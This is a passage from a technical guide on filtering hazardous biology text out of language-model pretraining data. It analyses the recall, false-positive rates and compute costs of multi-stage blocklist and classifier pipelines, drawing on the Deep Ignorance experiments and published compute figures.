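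The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on what the model has to tell apart. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary can easily tell a health question from a general request, but it would need some knowledge of virology to tell a dangerous virology question from a harmless one. In a further test by Rathi and Radford, small models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Token filtering therefore seems better suited to excluding a whole subject than to excluding part of one. The alternative from Lee and colleagues is also limited, because it assumes that users never get the model's weights.

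A token's subject may also be a poor guide to its effect on the model. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text could teach a dangerous ability without looking dangerous. In *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing what a model learned from which data, researchers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model mostly on biothreat proxy papers, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens they estimated to be most influential. Removing those tokens raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. They didn't compare the influential tokens with the ones a subject classifier would flag, so how well subject predicts influence is still unknown.

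Results on medicine also may not fully apply to dangerous subjects, because medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which makes it unusually easy to separate from other text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

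The other large uncertainty is whether filtering will keep working at larger scales. It became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford worry that this trend could reverse in larger models. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Labels may also become harder to get, because theirs came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer training a frontier model has no such model to use.

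## Combining a cheap filter with an expensive one

A multi-stage pipeline first runs a filter that takes little compute, such as a blocklist, over the whole corpus. It then passes only the flagged documents to a classifier that takes more compute, a step called escalation.

Developers also screen chatbot conversations this way. In the 2026 version of *Constitutional Classifiers*, lightweight classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system needs much less compute this way because the lightweight classifiers handle the vast majority of conversations on their own.

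### What the second stage costs

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs per token of the two stages, and let e be the share of tokens that the pipeline escalates. The expected cost is:

cost per token = c₁ + e × c₂

The pipeline uses less compute than running the second stage on everything if c₁ ÷ c₂ is less than 1 − e. A blocklist or fastText easily meets this condition because its c₁ is close to zero. The saving is smaller when the stages are similar in size. If a 150-million-parameter encoder escalates 9% of tokens to a 400-million-parameter one, the pipeline uses about 46% as much compute as running the larger encoder on everything.

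The share of documents escalated depends on the prevalence p and on the first stage's recall R₁ and false-positive rate F₁:

share of documents escalated = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × F₁

Suppose 1% of documents are target content, and a blocklist has 98% recall and an 8% false-positive rate. The blocklist sends 8.9% of documents to the second stage, and 89% of those are harmless. When the target is rare, most of the second stage's compute is spent on the first stage's false positives.

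A third stage adds e × e₂ × c₃, where e₂ is the share of escalated tokens that the second stage passes on. littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter* selects text suitable for young schoolchildren using data on the age at which people learn each word, then fastText, then ModernBERT.

### When both stages must agree

If the pipeline removes only documents that both stages flag, its recall and false-positive rate are:

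R = R₁ × R₂

F = F₁ × F₂

R₂ and F₂ describe the second stage's performance on escalated documents only, not on the whole corpus. Neither can exceed 1, so adding the second stage cannot increase recall or false positives. A hazardous page that the blocklist misses never reaches the classifier, so a better classifier would not catch it.

If the two stages make independent errors, R₂ and F₂ are the same on escalated documents as on any others, so the developer can measure each stage's rates separately and multiply them. Combining the blocklist above with a classifier that has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate then gives 88.2% recall and a 0.16% false-positive rate.

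Real errors are rarely independent because the same documents tend to be difficult for both stages. A vaccine paper contains many blocklist terms and also resembles the hazardous papers on which the classifier trained. If ρ is the correlation between the two stages' flags on harmless documents, and F₂ is now the classifier's rate on all harmless documents, then:

F = F₁ × F₂ + ρ × √(F₁(1 − F₁) × F₂(1 − F₂))

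If the two stages' false positives have a correlation of 0.3, the pipeline's false-positive rate rises from 0.16% to about 1.3%, eight times as high. Recall changes much less, because two stages with 98% and 90% recall have a combined recall between 88% and 90% no matter how their misses overlap.

The alternative is parallel flagging, in which a flag from either stage is enough to remove a document. Recall and false positives can then only rise or stay the same. For independent errors:

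R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂)

F = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂)

Parallel flagging saves little compute because the classifier must still process every document that the blocklist passes, which is 91% of the corpus in the example. The table compares the two arrangements at 1% prevalence.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocklist alone | 98% | 8% | 11% |
| Classifier alone | 90% | 2% | 31% |
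| Both must flag, independent errors | 88.2% | 0.16% | 85% |
| Both must flag, greatest possible overlap | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 99.8% | 9.84% | 9% |
| Either may flag, greatest possible overlap | 98% | 8% | 11% |

With the greatest overlap, requiring the filter and the classifier to agree gives the same result as using the classifier alone. Precision would be 31%, not the 85% calculated with the product rule, but the pipeline would still be worthwhile because the classifier would process only about 9% of the documents.

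### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

In O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the ModernBERT classifier ran only on those.

Both stages came from the same set of hazardous papers, so they probably miss some of the same hazardous documents. However, the classifier was also trained on harmless web pages that the blocklist had flagged, which should have reduced the overlap in false positives.

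The two-stage filter still removed most of the scientific papers and web pages that the blocklist alone removed. Both filters could be wrong about the papers they agree on, because two filters built from the same examples can make the same mistake.

The compute figures give a rough idea of how many tokens the blocklist escalated. O'Brien and colleagues report 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for filtering the pretraining data. If ModernBERT has 395 million parameters and reading text costs 2 × N × D, then:

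6.92 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 395 million) ≈ 88 billion tokens

That is about 17.5% of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, twice the share of documents escalated. Escalated documents would average about 2,500 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the rest, which fits the blocklist's tendency to flag long documents. The same calculation for the annealing data gives about 20% of tokens.

However, the reported FLOP figure also fits a different calculation. O'Brien and colleagues measured training compute of 8.32 × N × D, higher than the usual 6 × N × D. Half of that, 4.16 × N × D, gives 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if D is exactly 8.42% of the tokens. They may have assumed that 8.42% of documents contain 8.42% of tokens, in which case document length cannot be inferred from the FLOP figure. A developer planning a similar job should run the blocklist on a sample and count the escalated tokens directly.

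Under either calculation, the blocklist saved between 82% and 92% of the classifier's compute. But ModernBERT is so small that running it on the entire pretraining corpus would have taken only about 1% to 3% of the training compute. A developer who doubted the blocklist's recall on web pages could have skipped the blocklist and used only modestly more compute.

The classifier's threshold determined how much of the escalated text the pipeline returned to the corpus:

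| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed about 11% of the escalated pretraining documents, close to the share Llama had labeled hazardous in its sample. At 0.0105, it removed more than half of the escalated annealing documents. The main experiments used the lower threshold, so the second stage corrected fewer of the blocklist's mistakes than it could have.

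### How much the second stage changed the models

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter in every combination across pretraining and annealing. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens.

Two versions of the WMDP biology questions measured proxy knowledge. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the model doesn't see the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

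| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Proxy average | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

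All four filters lowered the proxy average by about 9 or 10 percentage points, roughly 60% to 67% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. The filtered models differ by only 1.1 points. Sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on the 868-question multiple-choice test, and the models rank differently on the two tests. Filtering worked, but the results are too close to show which combination removed the most knowledge.

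The general averages range more widely, from 55.5% to 57.9%, but much of the variation comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison, but 51.9% in another table in the paper that seems to describe the same model. Using the higher score would raise the unfiltered model's general average to 57.2% and remove most of the apparent benefit of filtering.

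The classifier may have helped a little on MMLU. The two models with only the blocklist in annealing scored about 43.2%, while the two with the classifier scored 43.9% and 44.8%. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%. O'Brien and colleagues also report that using the blocklist alone throughout training slightly lowered the MMLU score.

This small MMLU gain could come from replacement documents as well as from fewer wrongful removals. In the model with the blocklist in pretraining and the two-stage filter in annealing, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep a similar amount of scientific text. Other developers can do the same, since cleared documents are a useful supply of harmless text on subjects close to the target.

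The paper calls this combination the "Weak Filter", although most of training uses the stricter blocklist-only filter. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* describes the combination more clearly, as a strong filter in pretraining and a weak one in annealing.

Removing text also did relatively little harm in these experiments, because the filtered models repeated a small part of their data to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. A classifier that restores harmless documents would be more useful to a developer with little spare text or a large share of biomedical papers.

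O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the filter at a 0.5 threshold but left it out of their comparison of combinations. Including it would have made the comparison more revealing, because at that threshold the filter removed only about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist alone. If that model lost as much proxy knowledge as the others, that would be strong evidence that a more precise second stage can keep most of the flagged text in the training data.

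### When an extra filter didn't help

Chen and colleagues got worse results when they added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier after their fine-tuned one, even though the prompted classifier had a higher F1 score. They trained models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text, and compared the filters over a range of thresholds. The fine-tuned classifier alone gave a better balance between losing weapons-related knowledge and keeping ordinary chemistry and biology. Training on text from the two-step filter gave a slightly higher score on weapons-related questions than training on unfiltered text.

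If both steps had to flag a document, adding the prompted classifier could only reduce how much the filter removed at a given threshold. Removing less could explain a weaker effect but not an increase in the score, because a filter that removed nothing would leave the score unchanged. The small increase may be noise. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, only 8.7 points above chance, and the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points is about 5% of that margin. The model might also have learned something useful for the test from the replacement documents. Neither possibility explains why the two-step filter did worse than the fine-tuned classifier over a range of thresholds.

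Chen and colleagues offer the difference between real and synthetic documents as one explanation. It is convincing because the second step's task was much harder than the synthetic test used to measure F1. The second step had to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones that the fine-tuned classifier had already wrongly flagged, and the test contained few such harmless documents.

A simple prompt may also be a poor way to define harm, as they suggest, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Experts could label a few hundred real documents that the fine-tuned classifier flagged, and researchers could then measure the prompted classifier's recall and false-positive rate on them. Low recall would show that the second step was discarding correct flags. Testing a revised prompt could then show whether the wording was the cause.

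Flagging text with Chen and colleagues' list of weapons-related names in parallel with the classifier brought no consistent gain either. They suggest that the classifier already caught much of the text containing those names. If so, the list would have added little recall.

That explanation is plausible, but a broad test could also miss a real improvement. The list covered only some of the harms, so extra recall on those might barely change an average over all weapons-related questions. Comparing the scores on questions about the listed names would better test whether the list was useful.

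### When another stage pays

A pipeline can add a stage and remove only the documents that this stage also flags. This is useful only if the current filter wrongly flags a lot of valuable text. The new stage can't catch hazardous documents that earlier stages missed, and it will usually let through a few that they flagged correctly.

The benefit also shrinks with each stage. Suppose a blocklist escalates 1,000 documents, of which 110 are hazardous, about the same share as Llama found in its sample of flagged web pages. Each added classifier correctly flags 95% of the hazardous documents it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

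| Added classifier | Harmless documents returned | Hazardous documents let through | Harmless documents returned per hazardous one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 801 | 5.5 | 146 |
| Second | 80 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The first classifier is probably worth adding for most targets. By the third, the pipeline lets through almost as much hazardous text as harmless text. Correlated errors would make the later stages even worse, because each would receive the documents that earlier stages had already misclassified.

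A stage that needs a lot of compute becomes practical only after earlier stages have removed most of the corpus. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the 500 billion *Deep Ignorance* pretraining tokens would take 7 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the compute needed to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Running it only on the documents flagged by the blocklist would take about 19% to 39% of the training compute, depending on how long those documents are. Running it only on the documents left after the classifier at the 0.5 threshold would take about 2% to 4%. Even then, the large model could return at most 0.94% of the pretraining documents, so the developer would need a good reason to care about them.

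When both stages must flag a document, improving the stage with the lower recall can usually raise overall recall more. If the blocklist catches 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier flags 85% of those, overall recall is about 83%. A perfect blocklist would raise it only to 85%, while a classifier that flagged 95% would raise it to 93%. Lowering the classifier's threshold is the easiest change to try, though it also means less harmless text is returned to the dataset.

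If the first stage has low recall, improving the second stage won't help much. The developer can check for this by running the classifier on a random sample of documents that the blocklist passed, then having someone review those with the highest scores. In *Deep Ignorance*, classifying 1% of the text that the blocklist passed would have added only about 5% to 11% to the compute used to run the classifier on pretraining data. This check can't find hazardous text that the classifier also misses, so a person should also review some of the sample regardless of score.

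If recall is already good but filtering uses too much compute, the first stage needs better precision. O'Brien and colleagues expect that refining their blocklist would escalate fewer documents and so reduce filtering compute. The developer can test candidate first stages while keeping the second stage fixed, as Anthropic did when comparing first-stage filters for chatbot inputs. For a corpus, the best candidate escalates the fewest tokens while keeping the whole pipeline at the required recall.

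## Estimating the compute bill and running the job

Once developers have chosen the stages of a filter, they can estimate its cost before running it. They first calculate the FLOP from the number of parameters and tokens, then convert that figure to GPU-hours and money. The conversion is the uncertain step, because small classifiers rarely use a GPU at near its full speed.

### Scoring compute as a share of training compute

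Suppose a classifier with n parameters scores S tokens, and the developer then trains a model with N parameters on T tokens. Scoring takes 2 × n × S FLOP and training takes 6 × N × T, so:

scoring ÷ training = (n ÷ 3N) × (S ÷ T)

In a multi-stage pipeline, S counts only the tokens that reach the classifier, so escalation lowers the ratio.

If the developer scores exactly the text they train on, S ÷ T is 1. A 0.4-billion-parameter classifier then adds 0.4 ÷ (3 × 7), or about 1.9%, to the compute for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those active parameters. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, the same classifier adds about 0.03%.

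Developers often score far more text than they keep, which raises the share in proportion:

| Tokens scored for each token trained on | 7-billion-parameter model | 400 billion active parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 19% | 0.33% |

FineWeb-Edu falls just beyond the last row, with 1.3 trillion tokens kept out of 15 trillion scored. At that ratio, a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would add 22% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the selected text. With four passes, it would add about 5.5%. A developer who trains several models on the same corpus can also spread the classification compute across them.

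The factor of 6 can be too low for a real training run. O'Brien and colleagues' figure is 8.32, and they attribute most of the difference to activation checkpointing, which saves GPU memory by repeating part of the forward pass. With a factor of 8.32, the 1.9% becomes 1.4%.

The formula also explains why advice about classifiers depends on the size of the model being trained. Running a 70-billion-parameter classifier over every training token would take more than three times the compute of training the 7-billion-parameter model. For the model with 400 billion active parameters, the same classifier would add less than 6% to the training compute.

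### From FLOP to hours and dollars

The number of GPU-hours depends on the chip's peak speed and on utilization, the share of that speed the job achieves:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100 data-center GPU has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses. O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion during training, or 56% of that peak. The estimates below assume 40% for scoring, which a small model will reach only with careful batching.

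Rental prices vary more than the compute estimates do. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour for on-demand rental and quotes an aggregator's median of about $3.39. The article appears on the site of Akash, which rents out GPUs itself. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time from Amazon. Long contracts cost less, but according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

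At $3.39 per GPU-hour, scoring 15 trillion tokens once would cost:

| Classifier | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| fastText | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | none; up to 80,000 CPU-hours | about $3,200 |
| Encoder, 0.1 billion parameters | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $7,100 |
| Encoder, 0.4 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,400 | $29,000 |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | $5 million |

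The fastText cost assumes 4 cents per CPU-hour and the running time that Wang and colleagues describe, 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs. That time can't be estimated from FLOP, because fastText spends it reading text, splitting it into tokens and looking up vectors in memory. An H100 could do the arithmetic in under a minute. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter model leaves out the prompt and any text the model writes, so the true cost would be higher.

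Penedo and colleagues report that classifying these 15 trillion tokens for FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 H100-hours, which provides a check on the table. If their embedding model had about 0.1 billion parameters, it ran at only 14% utilization and used nearly three times the GPU-hours the table estimates for an encoder of that size. At 14%, the 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would need about 24,000 H100-hours and cost $82,000. Planners without their own measurements should budget for utilization closer to 14% than to 40%.

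### The *Deep Ignorance* ledger

O'Brien and colleagues listed the compute used for their two-stage filter, so the compute for classifier scoring can be compared with everything else. They put the training of one model at 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

| Job | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama's labels for web documents | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
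| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Scoring the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Scoring the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

About two-thirds of the filter's compute went to labels and synthetic documents. Scoring the corpus took about 0.25% of training compute. The version that used only the blocklist for pretraining data had a lower total of 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.61% of training compute.

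The largest row may be too high, because the paper is inconsistent about whether a 70-billion-parameter or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the scientific papers. With the larger model, the row's figure implies about 10,600 tokens per rewrite, which is reasonable for reading and rewriting a scientific paper. With the smaller model, the row falls to roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the whole filter to about 0.45% of training compute. Labels and rewrites would then account for only about two-fifths of the filter's compute.

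Labels and rewrites are mostly fixed costs. A developer who applied the same filter to 15 trillion tokens would need about 27 times as much compute for scoring but could reuse the labels. Labels and rewrites would then make up about 8% of the bill, even with the higher figure for rewrites.

In a smaller project, by contrast, labeling took more compute than scoring. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a filter for French medical text. Labeling 1 million documents with a language model took 78 H100-hours, while scoring 18.9 million documents with a fine-tuned encoder took 5.9 H100-hours. At that speed, scoring would take as long as labeling for a corpus of about 250 million documents.

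The *Deep Ignorance* list covers the finished filter but omits failed attempts and the earlier experiments with BERT and SciBERT. Development can take more compute than scoring if the developer judges each candidate filter by training a language model on its output. Wang and colleagues put the compute for one such test at 4,600 H100-hours, for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 380 billion tokens.

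Testing on an almost finished model takes about 110 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a run on 100 billion tokens. But that model had first been trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take about 13,000 hours at the same rate. Unless the developer already has a suitable model, the shorter test starts to save compute only after about 12 comparisons.

### Why 0.83% of the FLOP took so many hours

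O'Brien and colleagues also report that their "end-to-end filtering run" took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with 15,632 for training one model. By this measure, filtering used 18% as much compute as training, not 0.83%. At $3.39 per GPU-hour, filtering would cost about $9,800 and training about $53,000.

The two shares differ by a factor of 22, though both come from the same paper. At the speed the H100s reached in training, all the FLOP in the ledger would take about 130 GPU-hours, and scoring alone would take 38.

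O'Brien and colleagues don't itemize the 1.5 days. The figure probably covers the blocklist search, the classifier, and reading and writing the files, likely for both the pretraining and annealing data. It probably leaves out training the classifier, labeling and rewriting, since those are separate jobs. If so, the 38 hours is the fair comparison, and the run took about 75 times as long as its arithmetic required.

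Several causes could contribute to a gap like this:

- The FLOP count leaves out all work on ordinary processors, including the blocklist search. The project reserved 80 GPUs, and some may have sat idle while other processors prepared text for them.
- A small model gives a GPU little arithmetic to do for each piece of data it loads, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.
- Padding takes up GPU time without contributing any scores.
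- Number formats affect speed. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT in full 32-bit precision, and an H100 is much slower in that format than in 16-bit arithmetic. They don't say which format they used for scoring.
- When a language model writes labels or documents, it produces one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than reading does.

An efficient blocklist search can't explain much of the delay, since 100 processor cores could scan all 550 billion tokens in about four minutes. A program that searched for each of the 6,178 terms separately could explain more of it, because it would take those cores more than a day, even at 1 gigabyte per second per core.

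Scaled proportionally to 15 trillion tokens, the same run would need about 79,000 GPU-hours. Running the classifier on every document, without a blocklist, would take 8,400 GPU-hours at 40% utilization or 24,000 at 14%. A developer could therefore save more by fixing a slow program than by adding a blocklist as a first stage.

### What other large runs cost

Published runs use different chips and classifiers, but documents per second gives a rough comparison. The number for FineWeb assumes 695 tokens per document.

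| Text scored | Classifier | Documents | GPU-hours | Documents per second per GPU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb | Head on an embedding model | about 22 billion | 6,000 (H100) | 1,000 |
| French medical pages | Fine-tuned encoder | 18.9 million | 5.9 (H100) | 890 |
| Essential-Web | Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 23.6 billion | 90,000 (MI300X) | 73 |
| *Deep Ignorance* corpus | Blocklist, then encoder with 0.4 billion parameters | 499 million | 2,880 (H100) | 48 |
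| Chinese text for CCI3.0-HQ | Head on an encoder with 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 9,700 (A100) | 43 |

The last row comes from *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which describes a Chinese corpus filtered much as FineWeb-Edu was. Its classifier processed documents about 23 times more slowly than FineWeb-Edu's. Its encoder was probably about five times as large, and it ran on A100s, which have roughly a third of the peak speed of the H100s used for FineWeb-Edu. Together, these differences explain a factor of about 16, and longer documents or less efficient software could account for the rest.

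Compute time also depends on the type of output. *Where Does the Signal Live?* also ran GLiNER2, a model that picks out individual terms, over the same 18.9 million French pages. It took 76.4 hours, 13 times as long as the encoder that sorted the pages by subject. It processed documents from PDFs at about half the hourly rate, presumably because they were longer.

### How Essential AI cut its bill

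Essential AI labeled its 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories and reports the cost in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. The job took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X, or about a week on 512 chips. The company used Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, as the teacher, and trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on its labels. It also published the speed of both models with different prompts and outputs, from which the total time for each setup follows:

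| Model | Prompt | Output | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 32 billion parameters | Full | Full | 1.40 | 4.7 million |
| 32 billion parameters | None | Short | 6.30 | 1.0 million |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Full | Full | 5.07 | 1.3 million |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Full | Short | 50.91 | 129,000 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | Short | 70.28 | 93,000 |
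| 0.5 billion parameters | None | Classification head | 189.23 | 35,000 |

Switching to a model with one sixty-fourth of the parameters made labeling only 3.6 times as fast. The small model still had to generate an average of 791 tokens per document, which is slow because each new token needs another pass through the model. Essential AI converted the teacher's answers to a compact format of 51 tokens before training the small model on them. The shorter answers made the small model ten times as fast, although by the 2 × N × D rule they should have saved less than half the compute on a 1,000-token document.

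The last change was to leave out the prompt, which the small model no longer needed because fine-tuning had already taught it what to produce. This saved another factor of 1.4, even though the software could already reuse its calculations for the shared prompt. The original format covered only 8 of the 12 categories, so the real savings were probably larger than these figures.

A classification head would have increased speed by a further factor of 2.7, because it produces all the labels without generating text. It could also have produced an embedding of each document for later use. Essential AI did not use one for this first version but hopes to try it. A developer who needs only one yes-or-no label has little reason to have a model generate its answer as text.

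The company measured quality as agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa. On random documents, the small model averaged 0.71, compared with 0.74 for its teacher. But in the category covering leftover web code and other extraction errors, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27. A developer who trains one small model to reproduce several of a larger model's labels should check each label separately, particularly if only one of them concerns safety.

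The 90,000 hours don't include making the training labels. Essential AI had the 32-billion-parameter model label 104.6 million documents, which would take at least 21,000 GPU-hours at 1.40 documents per second per GPU. It then trained the small model on 82 billion tokens, but found that 12 billion gave similar agreement. At about 1,000 tokens per document, 12 million labels would have been enough and taken about 2,400 GPU-hours. Labeling in batches and stopping when the small model's accuracy levels off would avoid most of this work.

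### What to discard before scoring

Removing duplicates and low-quality documents before running the classifier reduces the compute needed. Essential AI began with 248.4 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing exact copies left 91.7 billion, and removing near-copies within each snapshot left 70.5 billion. A language filter cut this to 34.8 billion, and quality rules brought it to 23.6 billion. Classifying the raw collection would have taken more than ten times as many GPU-hours, close to a million.

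Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle within the cleaning stage in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. They first run quick rules for spam, boilerplate and malformed pages, then look for repeated lines and phrases, which takes more computation, and run their quality classifier last.

Some developers prefer to keep duplicates, or remove them only within each snapshot. They can still avoid scoring the same text twice by computing a hash, a short number derived from the text, and checking whether it already has a score. Essential AI used 64-bit hashes as document identifiers. Among 92 billion different documents, only a couple of hundred pairs would share a 64-bit hash by chance.

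A score can be reused only for exact copies. Essential AI treats documents as near-copies if their estimated overlap is at least 70%, so two versions of a paper could qualify even if only one includes a hazardous methods section. If both stay in the corpus, each needs its own score.

The method of removing duplicates also affects whether a developer can reuse earlier scores. Gowtham and colleagues found only small differences between four methods and chose a Bloom filter because it uses little memory. A Bloom filter is a table that records whether a program has probably seen a piece of text before. It doesn't record which earlier document matched, so it can't retrieve that document's score. A table of hashes and scores can retrieve the score but takes more space.

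### Keeping the GPUs busy

A GPU processes documents in batches. Unless the software can pack documents of different lengths together, it pads the shorter ones to match the longest. For a batch of seven 500-token pages and one 8,000-token report, the GPU processes 64,000 positions to score 11,500 real tokens, so 82% of the work is wasted.

Sorting documents by length before forming batches removes most of this waste, and sorting within each file is enough. Limiting each batch by total tokens rather than number of documents keeps batches of long documents from exceeding the available memory. Because sorting changes the order of the documents, the program must match each score to its document's identifier.

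Truncation, which means scoring only the beginning of each document, saves compute only on long documents. If 90% of a corpus's pages have 500 tokens and 10% have 6,000, cutting every document at 512 tokens reduces the total by about half. But the skipped text is all in the long documents, which are often the ones that matter most for a hazard filter. Developers who truncate anyway should record how many tokens of each document the classifier read, so that they can score the rest later.

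CPUs can also hold up the GPUs if they tokenize text too slowly. A GPU that classifies 1,000 pages per second processes about 700,000 tokens per second. In Wang and colleagues' run, each CPU handled about 52,000 tokens per second, including the fastText scoring. If tokenizing alone were that slow, each GPU would need about 13 CPUs. Tokenizing in advance avoids this, but the stored tokens can take up as much space as the text.

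Wang and colleagues spread most of their large jobs over many machines with Spark, a program for distributed data processing. Whatever the software, the developer should split the corpus into files that workers can process independently. If each file holds 100,000 documents, a GPU working at Essential AI's speed would finish one in about 23 minutes, so a crash would lose no more than that much of its work. Each worker should mark a file as complete only after writing all its scores. A final check should confirm that every document has exactly one score, because a skipped file can otherwise look like a file with nothing hazardous in it.

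A trial run is the best basis for a budget. Scoring 0.1% of FineWeb would take about 6 GPU-hours at the speed Penedo and colleagues report. The trial should cover every step from reading the files to writing the scores, and the sample should include files from different years and sources because document lengths vary. Dividing the trial's FLOP by its GPU time, and then by the GPU's peak FLOP per second, gives the actual utilization, which will probably be low at first and easy to improve.

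### Store the score, not the decision

A yes-or-no decision is useful at only one threshold. Scores take more space, but still little compared with the text. For 23.6 billion documents, an 8-byte identifier and a 4-byte score for each take up about 280 gigabytes, while the text takes up nearly 100 terabytes.

O'Brien and colleagues used the same classifier at thresholds of 0.0105 and 0.5. If the scores are stored, switching between them takes a pass over a table and no GPU time. The stored scores need enough precision for the lower threshold. Rounded to two decimal places, 0.006 and 0.014 both become 0.01, although only 0.014 is above 0.0105. FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores to whole-number grades, so anyone with only the grades can't try a cutoff of 2.5.

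For long documents, the developer should keep every chunk's score, not only the highest. The developer can then change the rule for combining chunks, or find the hazardous passage, without rerunning the classifier. In a multi-stage pipeline, documents that the blocklist passed have no classifier score. They need a separate value, because a zero would make it look as if the classifier had cleared them.

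Every table of scores should record the versions of the definition, labels and classifier that produced it, along with the chunk length and any truncation. A score of 0.6 may mean something quite different after the classifier is replaced. If a developer scores old snapshots with one version and new ones with another, a single threshold will amount to a different standard for each.

### What to run again after a change

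How much work a change requires depends on what the developer stored:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Nothing |
| New rule for combining chunks | Nothing, if each chunk has a stored score |
| Higher minimum number of blocklist terms | Nothing, if each document has a stored count |
| Additional blocklist terms | The blocklist search, then the classifier on newly flagged documents |
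| New crawl snapshot | The whole pipeline, on new documents only |
| More labels, or a different classifier | Classifier training and all classifier scoring |
| New definition | Labeling, both filters, all scoring and the accuracy tests |

Changing the definition takes the most compute because every later step depends on it. Based on the compute figures in *Deep Ignorance*, new labels, a new classifier and new scores would take about 0.4% of training compute if the rewritten papers were still usable. But if the developer has already trained the model, they would also have to train it again.

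Saving each document's embedding can avoid most of the compute needed to score the documents again for a new target. *CCI3.0-HQ* trained only the classification head, so saved embeddings would have made it possible to add a target without repeating the 9,700 GPU-hours. But embeddings for 23.6 billion documents would take about 36 terabytes, at 768 numbers per document and 2 bytes per number.

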